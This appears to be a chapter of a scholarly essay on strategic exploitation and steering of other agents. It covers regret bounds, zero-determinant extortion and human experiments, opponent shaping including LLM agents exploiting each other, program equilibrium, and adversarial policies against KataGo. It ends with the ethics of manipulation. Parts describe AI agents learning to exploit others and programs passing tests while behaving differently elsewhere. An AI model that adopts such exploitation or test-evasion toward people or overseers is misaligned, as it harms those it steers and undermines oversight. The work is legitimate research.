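Deng and colleagues proved that no optimizer can average more than the Stackelberg value over a long game against a learner whose swap regret per round tends to zero. They sort the rounds by what the learner played. In the rounds when the learner played Right, the optimizer's moves formed some mixture of Top and Bottom. Right must have been a best reply to that mixture, or very nearly, because otherwise the learner would have had swap regret. The Stackelberg value is by definition the most that the optimizer can get from any mixture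 when the learner plays a best reply to it, so the optimizer's average in those rounds is no higher than that. The same holds for the rounds when the learner played Left or Mid, and so for the whole game.

Some games don't need this defence. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to hold the optimizer to the Stackelberg value if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the learner has only two actions, A and B. With two actions, the only swap that ordinary regret doesn't cover is playing B for every A and A for every B. The regret for that swap is the regret for always playing A plus the regret for always playing B.

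In general, though, the learner needs low swap regret to be protected. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, showed that if an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of rewards, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value would give it. Known algorithms provide this protection with a bound only moderately weaker than the one for ordinary regret. They keep ordinary regret to the order of √(T log N) and swap regret to the order of √(TN log N), so the swap-regret bound is about three times larger for a learner with ten actions.

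The defence is harder to arrange when the learner has private information, as when a buyer knows what the goods are worth to it on each occasion. Mansour and colleagues found games in which an optimizer gets more than the corresponding Stackelberg value even if the learner runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value of the goods.

### How much there is to gain

The results about long games don't rule out gains in shorter ones. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies zero-sum games against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. This algorithm chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the learning rate η times the action's total payoff so far.

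An optimizer can get some of the gain without risk. In rock-paper-scissors with pencil, such a learner takes time to stop playing pencil, and until it does, the optimizer gains just by playing its equilibrium strategy. By the formula in Assos and colleagues, this gain totals about 0.29/η, or 29 for a learning rate η of 0.01. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the formula gives zero.

An optimizer that takes risks can gain more. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. If the optimizer alternates between heads and tails, the learner starts each pair of rounds undecided, leans towards heads after seeing heads, and then faces tails. Its average loss is tanh(η) per pair of rounds, or about 0.1 when η is 0.1. However, an opponent who noticed the pattern would win every round. Designers also tend to choose a lower η for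 a longer game, which drives the loss per round towards zero.

A seller may gain much more. Assos and colleagues cite a result by Braverman and colleagues on repeated auctions with a single buyer. If the buyer uses a common learning algorithm called EXP3, the seller can take nearly all the value the trades create.

But an optimizer that knows exactly how a learner works may still be unable to work out the best way to exploit it. Assos and colleagues considered a learner that uses fictitious play, which means it always plays the best reply to the other player's past moves. They proved that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always get within an arbitrarily small percentage of the optimizer's best possible total in time polynomial in the size of the game, the number of rounds and the precision required. The proof leaves open whether an efficient algorithm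 could make the shortfall per round shrink to zero as games get longer.

Facing several learners at once can also leave the optimizer worse off. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) constructed a game in which two no-regret learners fall into a cycle that leaves the optimizer with −1/3 a round, although the game's Stackelberg value is 0 even on the most pessimistic definition.

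### Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the examples so far, the optimizer profits from a mistake. A player can also profit by giving the other a good reason to do what she wants.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can reward and punish each other. For decades, the best-known advice for this repeated game was to play tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move.

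Press and Dyson (2012) discovered in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can force an unequal split. In one of their examples, she cooperates with the probability given here, which depends only on the previous round.

| Previous round | Her payoff | His payoff | Her chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
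| She cooperated, he defected | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To see what this does, call the amount by which a payoff exceeds 1 the player's surplus. Count her last move as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, and compare it with her chance of cooperating next. In every row, the change is

(her surplus − 3 × his surplus) / 26.

After mutual cooperation, for example, both have a surplus of 2, so the change is (2 − 6)/26 = −2/13, and her chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13. Over a long game, her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes must average zero. Her average surplus is therefore three times his, whatever he does. Press and Dyson proved this differently, using a determinant that equals zero, so strategies that tie the two scores together like this are called *zero-determinant* strategies.

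If he never cooperates, both players get 1 point a round. If he cooperates half the time at random, he gets 1.52 and she gets 2.56. If he always cooperates, he gets 1.91 and she gets 3.73, which is more than she would get from mutual cooperation. Cooperating more raises his score, but it raises hers three times as much. Neither remembering more of the game nor changing his strategy quickly helps him.

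But if she demands too large a multiple of his surplus, his best score falls towards 1 and he has hardly any reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson distinguished two kinds of opponent. One, the "evolutionary" player, adjusts his strategy to raise his own score without considering the other player's. In their simulations, he always ended up cooperating fully with a player whose strategy held her gains above the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of his. With a multiple of five, for instance, she averaged 3.94 points per round and he averaged 1.59.

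The other kind of opponent has a theory of mind, meaning that he realises she might change her strategy in response to what he does. For him, the game is like an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. He can defect, which lowers his score a little and hers more, in the hope that she will settle for a fairer split. Press and Dyson added that this works only if she is watching what he does. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", he lowers his own score and gains nothing by defecting. She can therefore benefit from being a process that he can't influence.

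Extortion fits premise 3 less neatly than exploiting learners does. The extorted player's best reply to the extortioner's fixed strategy is to cooperate, so someone who assumed that he was rational and cared only about his own score would predict that extortion would succeed. Whether extortion works on real people depends on how they behave.

### Extortion against people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds for money against a computer program and were not told what they were playing against. Some programs used extortion, and others used a "generous" zero-determinant strategy, which never earns more than the other player. The best reply to either is to cooperate every time.

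The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones because people cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds, compared with 34.2%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated. Against the harsher of the two extortionate programs, cooperating 10% less often cost a person about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

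A player using a process model fitted to these results would choose generosity, whereas a player who assumed that people maximise their own earnings would choose extortion. The process model is again more profitable, but here it leads the player to act more kindly.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had needed more time, or would have behaved differently if they had known they were facing a computer. They tested both ideas with 256 students. Half played 500 rounds and half played 60, and half of each group knew the opponent was a computer.

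Extortion did better than generosity only when people played 500 rounds and knew they faced a computer. In that condition, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26, and people cooperated about equally often with both. When people knew they faced a computer but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When they didn't know, the generous program earned more, by a wider margin over 500 rounds than over 60.

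Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine. This agrees with Press and Dyson's remark about lunch, since there is little point in punishing something you don't expect to change. The gains from extortion were still modest. Its average payoff per round was slightly below the 3 that steady mutual cooperation yields, although it reached 3.13 over the last 60 rounds.

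When people play against other people, the results depend on what the game rewards. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs, a player could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead of their partner. Many of those who won the bonus behaved like extortioners and did not soften when their partners retaliated. Without the bonus money, they would have earned less than the generous players in pairs that were not offered a bonus. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort more than their share, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

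Extortion is often not the best use of knowledge about other players, even if they are simple programs. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, generated 1,000 random pairs of opponents that remember only the last round. For each pair, they calculated the best strategy with the same one-round memory for a player who knew how both opponents behaved. In many cases, that strategy was far from extortionate. They also found that a longer memory could help against two opponents at once, though it doesn't help against one.

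Extortioners also do badly against each other. If each of two players insists on three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and found that extortion was unstable in large populations while generosity did well. But when they removed extortioners from the simulation, average payoffs fell. Extortioners had helped populations of defectors begin cooperating because, unlike players who always defect, they reward cooperation.

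### Shaping how others learn

Press and Dyson's player fixes her strategy and waits for the other player to adapt. Machine learning researchers have built programs that learn to influence what other programs learn, a technique they call *opponent shaping*.

The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Suppose two programs have policies that depend on adjustable numbers θ₁ and θ₂, and that their expected payoffs are J₁(θ₁, θ₂) and J₂(θ₁, θ₂). An ordinary learner treats the other program as a fixed part of its surroundings and adjusts θ₁ to raise J₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA assumes that the other program is about to take a learning step of its own, and adjusts θ₁ to raise

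J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂J₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

The added term is the second program's next learning step, where η is its learning rate and ∇₂J₂ is the direction in which changing θ₂ would raise its payoff fastest. Because this direction depends on θ₁, the first program can choose its policy partly to influence what the second program learns.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners usually end up defecting all the time. Two programs that use LOLA typically learn something like tit-for-tat and cooperate. Each is trained to maximize only its own reward, and it does this by steering the other's learning. When one program cooperates only with cooperators, the other gets more reward from cooperating, so its next learning step moves it toward cooperation.

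LOLA is fragile, however. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) found that it often ended in constant defection when the policies were neural networks. Two networks can behave identically but have different parameters, and LOLA could update them in very different ways. A program that infers its opponent's policy from play has no way to determine which parameters to assume. Zhao and colleagues' version, POLA, measures changes in behaviour rather than in parameters, and it learned to cooperate more reliably.

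LOLA also predicts only one step ahead and requires the other program's learning rule. A later method, M-FOS, doesn't need the rule. It treats the other program's whole course of learning as one long game and learns by trial and error how its own behaviour steers that program. Another method, SHAPER, does the same with a single network that carries information over from earlier episodes.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Two copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2b-it, played each other in episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated itself after each episode to earn more. The shaper updated itself only after five episodes, to raise its total over all five, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. It could therefore learn to accept early losses if they changed the opponent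 in a useful way.

The table gives the average payoffs per round after training. In Chicken, each player wants to go straight while the other swerves, and both do badly if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, both players do best if they both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
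| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in which the shaper likes mutual cooperation best | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated at first, then sharply reduced its cooperation to a level that still kept the opponent cooperating. It stayed at that level for a while before reducing its cooperation to almost nothing. It did about as well whether opponents started out more or less inclined to cooperate. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not turn it into a successful shaper.

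The exploitation is striking, but it reflects the opponent's weakness as much as the shaper's skill. An opponent that earns 0.10 a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, and one that earns −0.99 in matching pennies could have averaged 0 by choosing at random. A no-regret algorithm would eventually have avoided both losses. The experiments used one small model and games with two moves, and the players couldn't talk to each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping others or harder to shape.

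The cooperative results also need careful interpretation. In the last game, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, so it no longer faced a dilemma. The opponent still did, and the shaper taught it to cooperate. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to the shaper cooperating and the opponent defecting.

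Stag Hunt needed no such change. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, because neither learner could gain by switching to stag alone. The shaper was rewarded only for its own payoff, but it led its opponent to hunt stag in every run, and both players' payoffs roughly tripled.

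## When the other player models back

Most of the players who lost out in those games were not trying to predict the player steering them. Premise 2 of the argument for steering is that an agent can model other minds as cause and effect. This is harder when the other mind is about as capable as the agent, knows that it is being predicted, and has its own model of the agent.

### Defying a prediction

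Suppose a burglar can enter a warehouse by the front door or the back, and a guard can watch only one. The burglar cares more about surprising the guard than about which door he uses. Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that nobody can rationally predict such a person, even if the world is deterministic.

The argument assumes that the burglar knows everything the guard knows about him and has time to work out what follows from it. If that information implies that the burglar will use the front door, he can draw the same conclusion and use the back. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. It doesn't help the guard to allow for the burglar doing the opposite of what is predicted, because the burglar can follow that reasoning too.

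The burglar could also toss a coin, but then the guard would be right half the time. He does better by repeating the guard's reasoning, if he can, although the advantage over choosing at random shrinks as the number of doors grows. A third person who watched them both might predict the burglar, unless he wanted to defy her as well. Scriven noted that someone with n options can be sure of defying only n − 1 predictors, since n predictors might each predict a different option.

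In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson thought the argument relied on an unstated premise, that the guard and the burglar can both finish their calculations. How much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. If each can finish only by taking more steps than the other has time for, they can't both finish. For example, if the guard has time for 1,000 steps and the burglar for 900, the guard finishes and the burglar never learns the prediction, so the guard is right. If the numbers are reversed, the guard has to guess.

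Any burglar, then, could face a guard with enough computing power to predict him, and any guard could face a burglar who escapes prediction. Scriven needed a single burglar who could escape every possible guard. Lewis and Richardson also considered a burglar who can put off his choice until he has finished calculating, however long that takes. If the guard had the same freedom, neither would ever finish, so both would have to be capable of endless calculation, which Lewis and Richardson thought impossible even in principle.

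On this account, a mind with far more computing power than the people around it might well predict them, but it couldn't count on predicting its equals.

The weaker party has the opposite problem, which is that it cannot foresee every move of a cleverer agent. Writers on AI call this Vinge's principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. If you could always predict a chess champion's moves, you could play as well as the champion by making those moves yourself. You can still predict that the champion will beat you. A rational-agent model is useful here because it lets you predict the result without predicting the moves. People facing a much more capable machine might therefore have to rely on a rational-agent model of it, even if the machine had a good process model of them. But the principle doesn't rule out that they could foresee some of the machine's moves, and those might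 be enough to beat it.

### Learning to predict a rational opponent

Even players with unlimited computing power can't always predict each other. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) studied perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs and can learn only from each other's moves.

In one example, Ann and Beth play a version of matching pennies every day. Ann wins if the coins match, and the loser buys the winner a snack that depends on which sides are showing. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

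Suppose Beth has been alternating and Ann expects tails next. Ann wants to match, so she plays tails for certain. But if Beth is good at predicting Ann, she foresees this and plays heads, so Ann's prediction is wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them has to randomise.

A strictly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose Beth values winning a coke at 2 and winning chips at 1.5, and loses 2 when she buys an ice cream and 3 when she buys a milkshake. If she thinks Ann will play heads with probability p, the two sides are worth

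heads: −2p + 1.5(1 − p)
tails: 2p − 3(1 − p).

These are equal only when p = 9/17. Beth bases her forecast on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. Only a finite number of sequences of moves are possible by any given day, so she has only a finite number of possible forecasts. If her tastes could have been any numbers within some range, the probability that one of those forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is zero.

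Foster and Young's theorem extends this from players who care only about the current round to players who also care about later ones. It starts with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses every action, then adds small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous range of width λ, to the payoffs. If λ is small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not tend to zero. Play doesn't settle close to an equilibrium either.

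The proof uses the fact that either player can earn about zero by tossing a coin. The players' payoffs nearly cancel, so if both predict well, both must expect to earn about zero. But if one were predictable, the other could expect to earn more. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which is rational only for payoffs that occur with probability zero.

An outsider may find the players easier to understand than they find each other. For instance, if both use fictitious play in matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium.

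The theorem also depends on the players being strictly rational. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, if both players tossed a coin each round, each could correctly predict the other's probabilities. Each would lose at most λ/2 a round by tossing the coin instead of playing the slightly better side. This slight irrationality would make both players predictable, but it would leave almost nothing for either to exploit.

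### Making mutual models consistent

Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies that also includes the best replies to beliefs about that same set.

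*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy either cooperates until a certain round and then defects, or cooperates forever. If either player defects while it is still cooperating, it defects for the rest of the game. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, one of them is a best reply. But the set leaves out most of what a player might do. If players can use any program, each may try to simulate the other simulating them, and neither simulation ends.

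A *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoids this regress. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. A program can ask whether some program plays heads with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it can answer at random.

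Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to play heads than tails, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. This is Scriven's burglar in code. A definite answer would be false, but the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then plays heads with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random, so the oracle's answers are consistent.

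Wyeth and colleagues consider every strategy that a program can compute with the oracle's help. The set includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best replies to beliefs about the set, which solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs eventually come close to an equilibrium.

A similar result holds for players who don't know what game they are in, or even that there are other players, if they use *Thompson sampling*. Each player picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, weighted by the hypothesis's current probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Over time, the probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best reply tends to 1.

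These results don't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which requires payoffs that could be any real numbers in a range. Wyeth and colleagues' setting excludes such payoffs. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value, so rational players can randomise.

Consistency requires all the players to share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption, though they speculate that members of a common culture might come close. The oracles are also only "limit-computable", which means a program can produce answers that get closer and closer to the oracle's, but nobody can tell how close they are at any point. The theorems also establish only that the players will eventually play well, not how long that will take.

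If players could meet this requirement, they would have little left to exploit in each other. In matching pennies, very impatient players with these beliefs end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, and neither can gain from knowing how the other works.

### Agents that predict themselves

Methods for shaping what other agents learn, such as LOLA, often assume that those agents aren't doing the same. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call this a flaw and trace it to the assumption that an agent stands outside the world it predicts. Their "embedded" agents predict their own actions as well as everything else, and form beliefs about whole universes that each contain the agent, its surroundings and any other agents.

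Such an agent can use its own behaviour as evidence about others. Two AI systems might behave alike because they are copies of one model, or because they found similar solutions to the same task. Meulemans and colleagues also show that a preference for simple hypotheses leads agents to expect such similarities, because a universe with similar agents takes less code to describe.

This changes what the agent does in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. Suppose the payoffs are the usual ones and the agent believes its copy will choose as it does with probability q. If it learned that it was about to cooperate, it would expect a payoff of 3q, and if it learned that it was about to defect, it would expect q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

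Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose whichever action would be the best news. Under *causal decision theory*, only what the action would bring about matters. The agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice, so on the causal theory it should defect whatever q is. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential answer for embedded agents, but their mathematics doesn't settle this old dispute among philosophers.

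They define an *embedded equilibrium* as a stable pattern in which each agent does best given the real similarities between them. They prove that embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge approximately to a subjective version of this equilibrium, in which each agent does best given its own beliefs about those similarities. They use reflective oracles to guarantee the grain of truth, so the agents are ideals that nobody could build exactly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a more practical experiment with neural networks, in which agents that adapted to their opponents during a game could be extorted, and pairs of extortioners learned to cooperate.

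The agent that cooperates with its copy has an excellent model of the copy but isn't steering it, because nothing the agent does affects what the copy sees or undergoes.

### Programs that read each other

People can also cooperate by letting others inspect the mechanism that will act for them. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the *program equilibrium*, a set of programs where no player can do better by changing only their own. The payoffs below are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also uses for games between programs.

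The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But CliqueBot is so brittle that it would defect against a copy of itself with one extra space in the code.

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") bases its choice on what the other program does rather than on the exact text of its code. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

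Two DupocBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, and so on. But under Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself.

1. Let S be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot.
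2. According to the program's code, if its search finds a proof of S, it cooperates, which makes S true.
3. The formal system can check this by examining the code, so it can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length. Andrew Critch published one in 2019, and in 2022 he and his colleagues used it to show that two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is large enough. Earlier work by Bárász and colleagues used "modal agents", which can rely on proofs of any length. They are named after modal logic, which logicians use to reason about what is provable.

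A pair of DupocBots is also an equilibrium. Each player already gets 3, and switching to another program that cooperates with DupocBot would yield at most 3. Switching to one that defects would yield at most 1, because a sound system can't prove that a defecting program will cooperate, so DupocBot would defect too.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved a problem open since 2022 by proving that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. A computer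 has checked the proof.

| DupocBot's opponent | DupocBot's move | DupocBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another DupocBot | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| A program that always cooperates | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| A program that always defects | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| CupodBot | Defect | 5 | 0 |

Neither program's code mentions payoffs or goals. DupocBot can cooperate safely because it treats its opponent purely as a mechanism. A player here would lose by hiding how its mechanism works, whereas the argument for steering tends to link modelling someone as a mechanism with taking advantage of them.

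The cooperation requires each program to observe something about the other that the other can't fake. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other program observes, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program without reading its code may leave this loophole, because the program can behave well on the tests and differently elsewhere.

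Searching for proofs about large programs is also impractical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models to read an opponent's code and infer roughly what it does. This is easier but lacks the guarantee that a proof would provide.

### Refusing to give in to threats

Being predictable can also protect an agent from threats. Suppose the buyer threatens to spread a rumour about the supplier unless she cuts her price by 8. The rumour would cost her 15, and spreading it would cost him 3. If she decides only after he threatens her, and she believes him, she gives in and loses 8 instead of 15.

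If he knows she never gives in, the threat is pointless, because he would get no discount and would lose 3 by carrying it out. If she gives in with probability y and he always carries out his threats, he gains by threatening her only if 8y > 3(1 − y), or y > 3/11. So she can deter him even if she sometimes gives in, as long as he expects her to do so less than about 27% of the time.

A rational-agent model that considers only what serves her once he has made the threat predicts that she will give in. A process model of her policy predicts that she won't, which gives him a reason not to threaten her. Her policy serves her goals by deterring people who can predict it, even though following it would hurt her if someone did threaten her.

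Her policy doesn't protect her if the buyer hasn't noticed it or makes threats out of habit. In those cases, she loses 15 by refusing. He could also try to become known for threatening everyone and always following through, hoping that she will abandon her policy first. The calculation above doesn't show which of them would give in.

Some evidence comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where extortion works a little like a standing threat. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament of 204 strategies and measured how closely each one's play resembled extortion. Three of the strategies designed for extortion came 200th, 201st and 202nd by total score. One of them, ZD-Extort-2, outscored its opponent in 85% of matches but averaged only 1.82 points a turn, because about 65% of turns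 ended in mutual defection. The winning strategy outscored its opponent in only 23% of matches but averaged 2.94 points a turn.

The highest-scoring strategies, which their designers had trained to maximise their scores, adapted to their opponents. They didn't extort each other, because each could resist, but they did extort many of the weaker strategies.

### Feeding a model false data

An agent that knows someone is learning from its behaviour can change what they learn. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour, to avoid tracking changes. That assumption is risky if the other agent has noticed the modelling. If the supplier knew about the buyer's notes, she could refuse low evening offers on small orders so that he would stop trying them on large ones.

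Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found a less obvious case, in which people have a reason to lie to software that is trying to serve them. Advertisers, for example, often tell a program what a sale is worth to them and let it bid on their behalf, and they may have a reason to misstate that value.

In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit. If they produce quantities q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Each firm reports its cost to its program, and the two programs then learn how much to produce by adjusting to each other's output.

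| Costs the firms report | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, firm 2 reports 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8, its program produces more than the most profitable amount for the firm at the rival's current output. But the rival's program learns to produce less in response, and firm 1 ends up with a higher profit than if it had reported its true cost. Both programs only minimise regret, and neither is designed to influence the other. Firm 1, however, has a model of both programs, and it steers the rival's program by giving its own a false cost.

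The rival can do the same. In equilibrium, both firms report 2/5 and earn less than if both had told the truth. Only their customers benefit, through the lower price.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a player can gain by reporting false payoffs to its own program even if it has an action that is best whatever the other player does. This can happen if the player could get more by committing to some other strategy first, and is free enough in what it can report. In related work on auctions, they found that users gain by misreporting to their programs in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and people normally have no reason to lie. In a first-price auction, where bidders usually bid less than the item is worth to them, users prefer to tell their programs the truth.

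### Beating a superhuman player

Even a very capable player can have exploitable weaknesses. Go programs have long played better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. In the most successful attack, KataGo failed to protect a group of its stones that formed a ring, and the attacker captured it.

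The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched further ahead, examining up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer then trained it on positions from these attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers trained new attackers against the improved versions, and one won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer added more positions to the training data in February 2024, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. This attacker used a larger, more oblong ring than the original. The training had helped, since the new attacks won less often than the first ones had against the undefended program, but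 human players could deal with all of these positions easily.

Vinge's principle is true of KataGo in ordinary play, since a person who could foresee all its moves would be just as strong. But its opponents needed to foresee only one kind of mistake. A process model of that weakness let a human exploit and beat a program that was far better at Go.

The attackers' one great advantage was that they could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo. During a match, KataGo didn't learn from its losses or model what its opponent knew. Its developer studied the losses and updated it months later, and after each update the attackers had to train again.

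## Steering people and reasoning with them

Exploiting KataGo's blind spot for ring-shaped groups doesn't wrong KataGo, but steering a person can wrong them. It doesn't always, as when the buyer steers the supplier by making a fair offer. A definition of manipulation should explain why some steering wrongs a person and some doesn't. We can test a definition on three cases.

- A surgeon tells a patient, truthfully, that one in ten people die of the operation he is considering. She could have said that nine in ten survive, but she thinks he should refuse, and she expects the first wording to scare him more.
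- The buyer tells the supplier that she is the toughest negotiator he has ever met. He thinks nothing of the kind. He hopes she will warm to him and accept 92.
- A pupil believes that heavy things fall faster than light ones. His teacher knows from experience that pupils nod when she tells them otherwise and then go on believing it. So she gets him to bet on which of two balls will land first, and drops them.

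Most people would condemn the buyer, approve of the teacher and hesitate over the surgeon, though all three use a process model to steer someone.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure.

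If subliminal advertising worked the way people imagine, it would clearly bypass reason, because a message people didn't notice would make them want a drink. None of the three cases works like that. The patient still weighs the risk of dying, and the supplier still considers the price, though in a better mood. If manipulation has to bypass deliberation entirely, the flattering lie doesn't qualify. Neither do guilt trips, nagging or making someone doubt her own judgement, though most people would call these manipulative.

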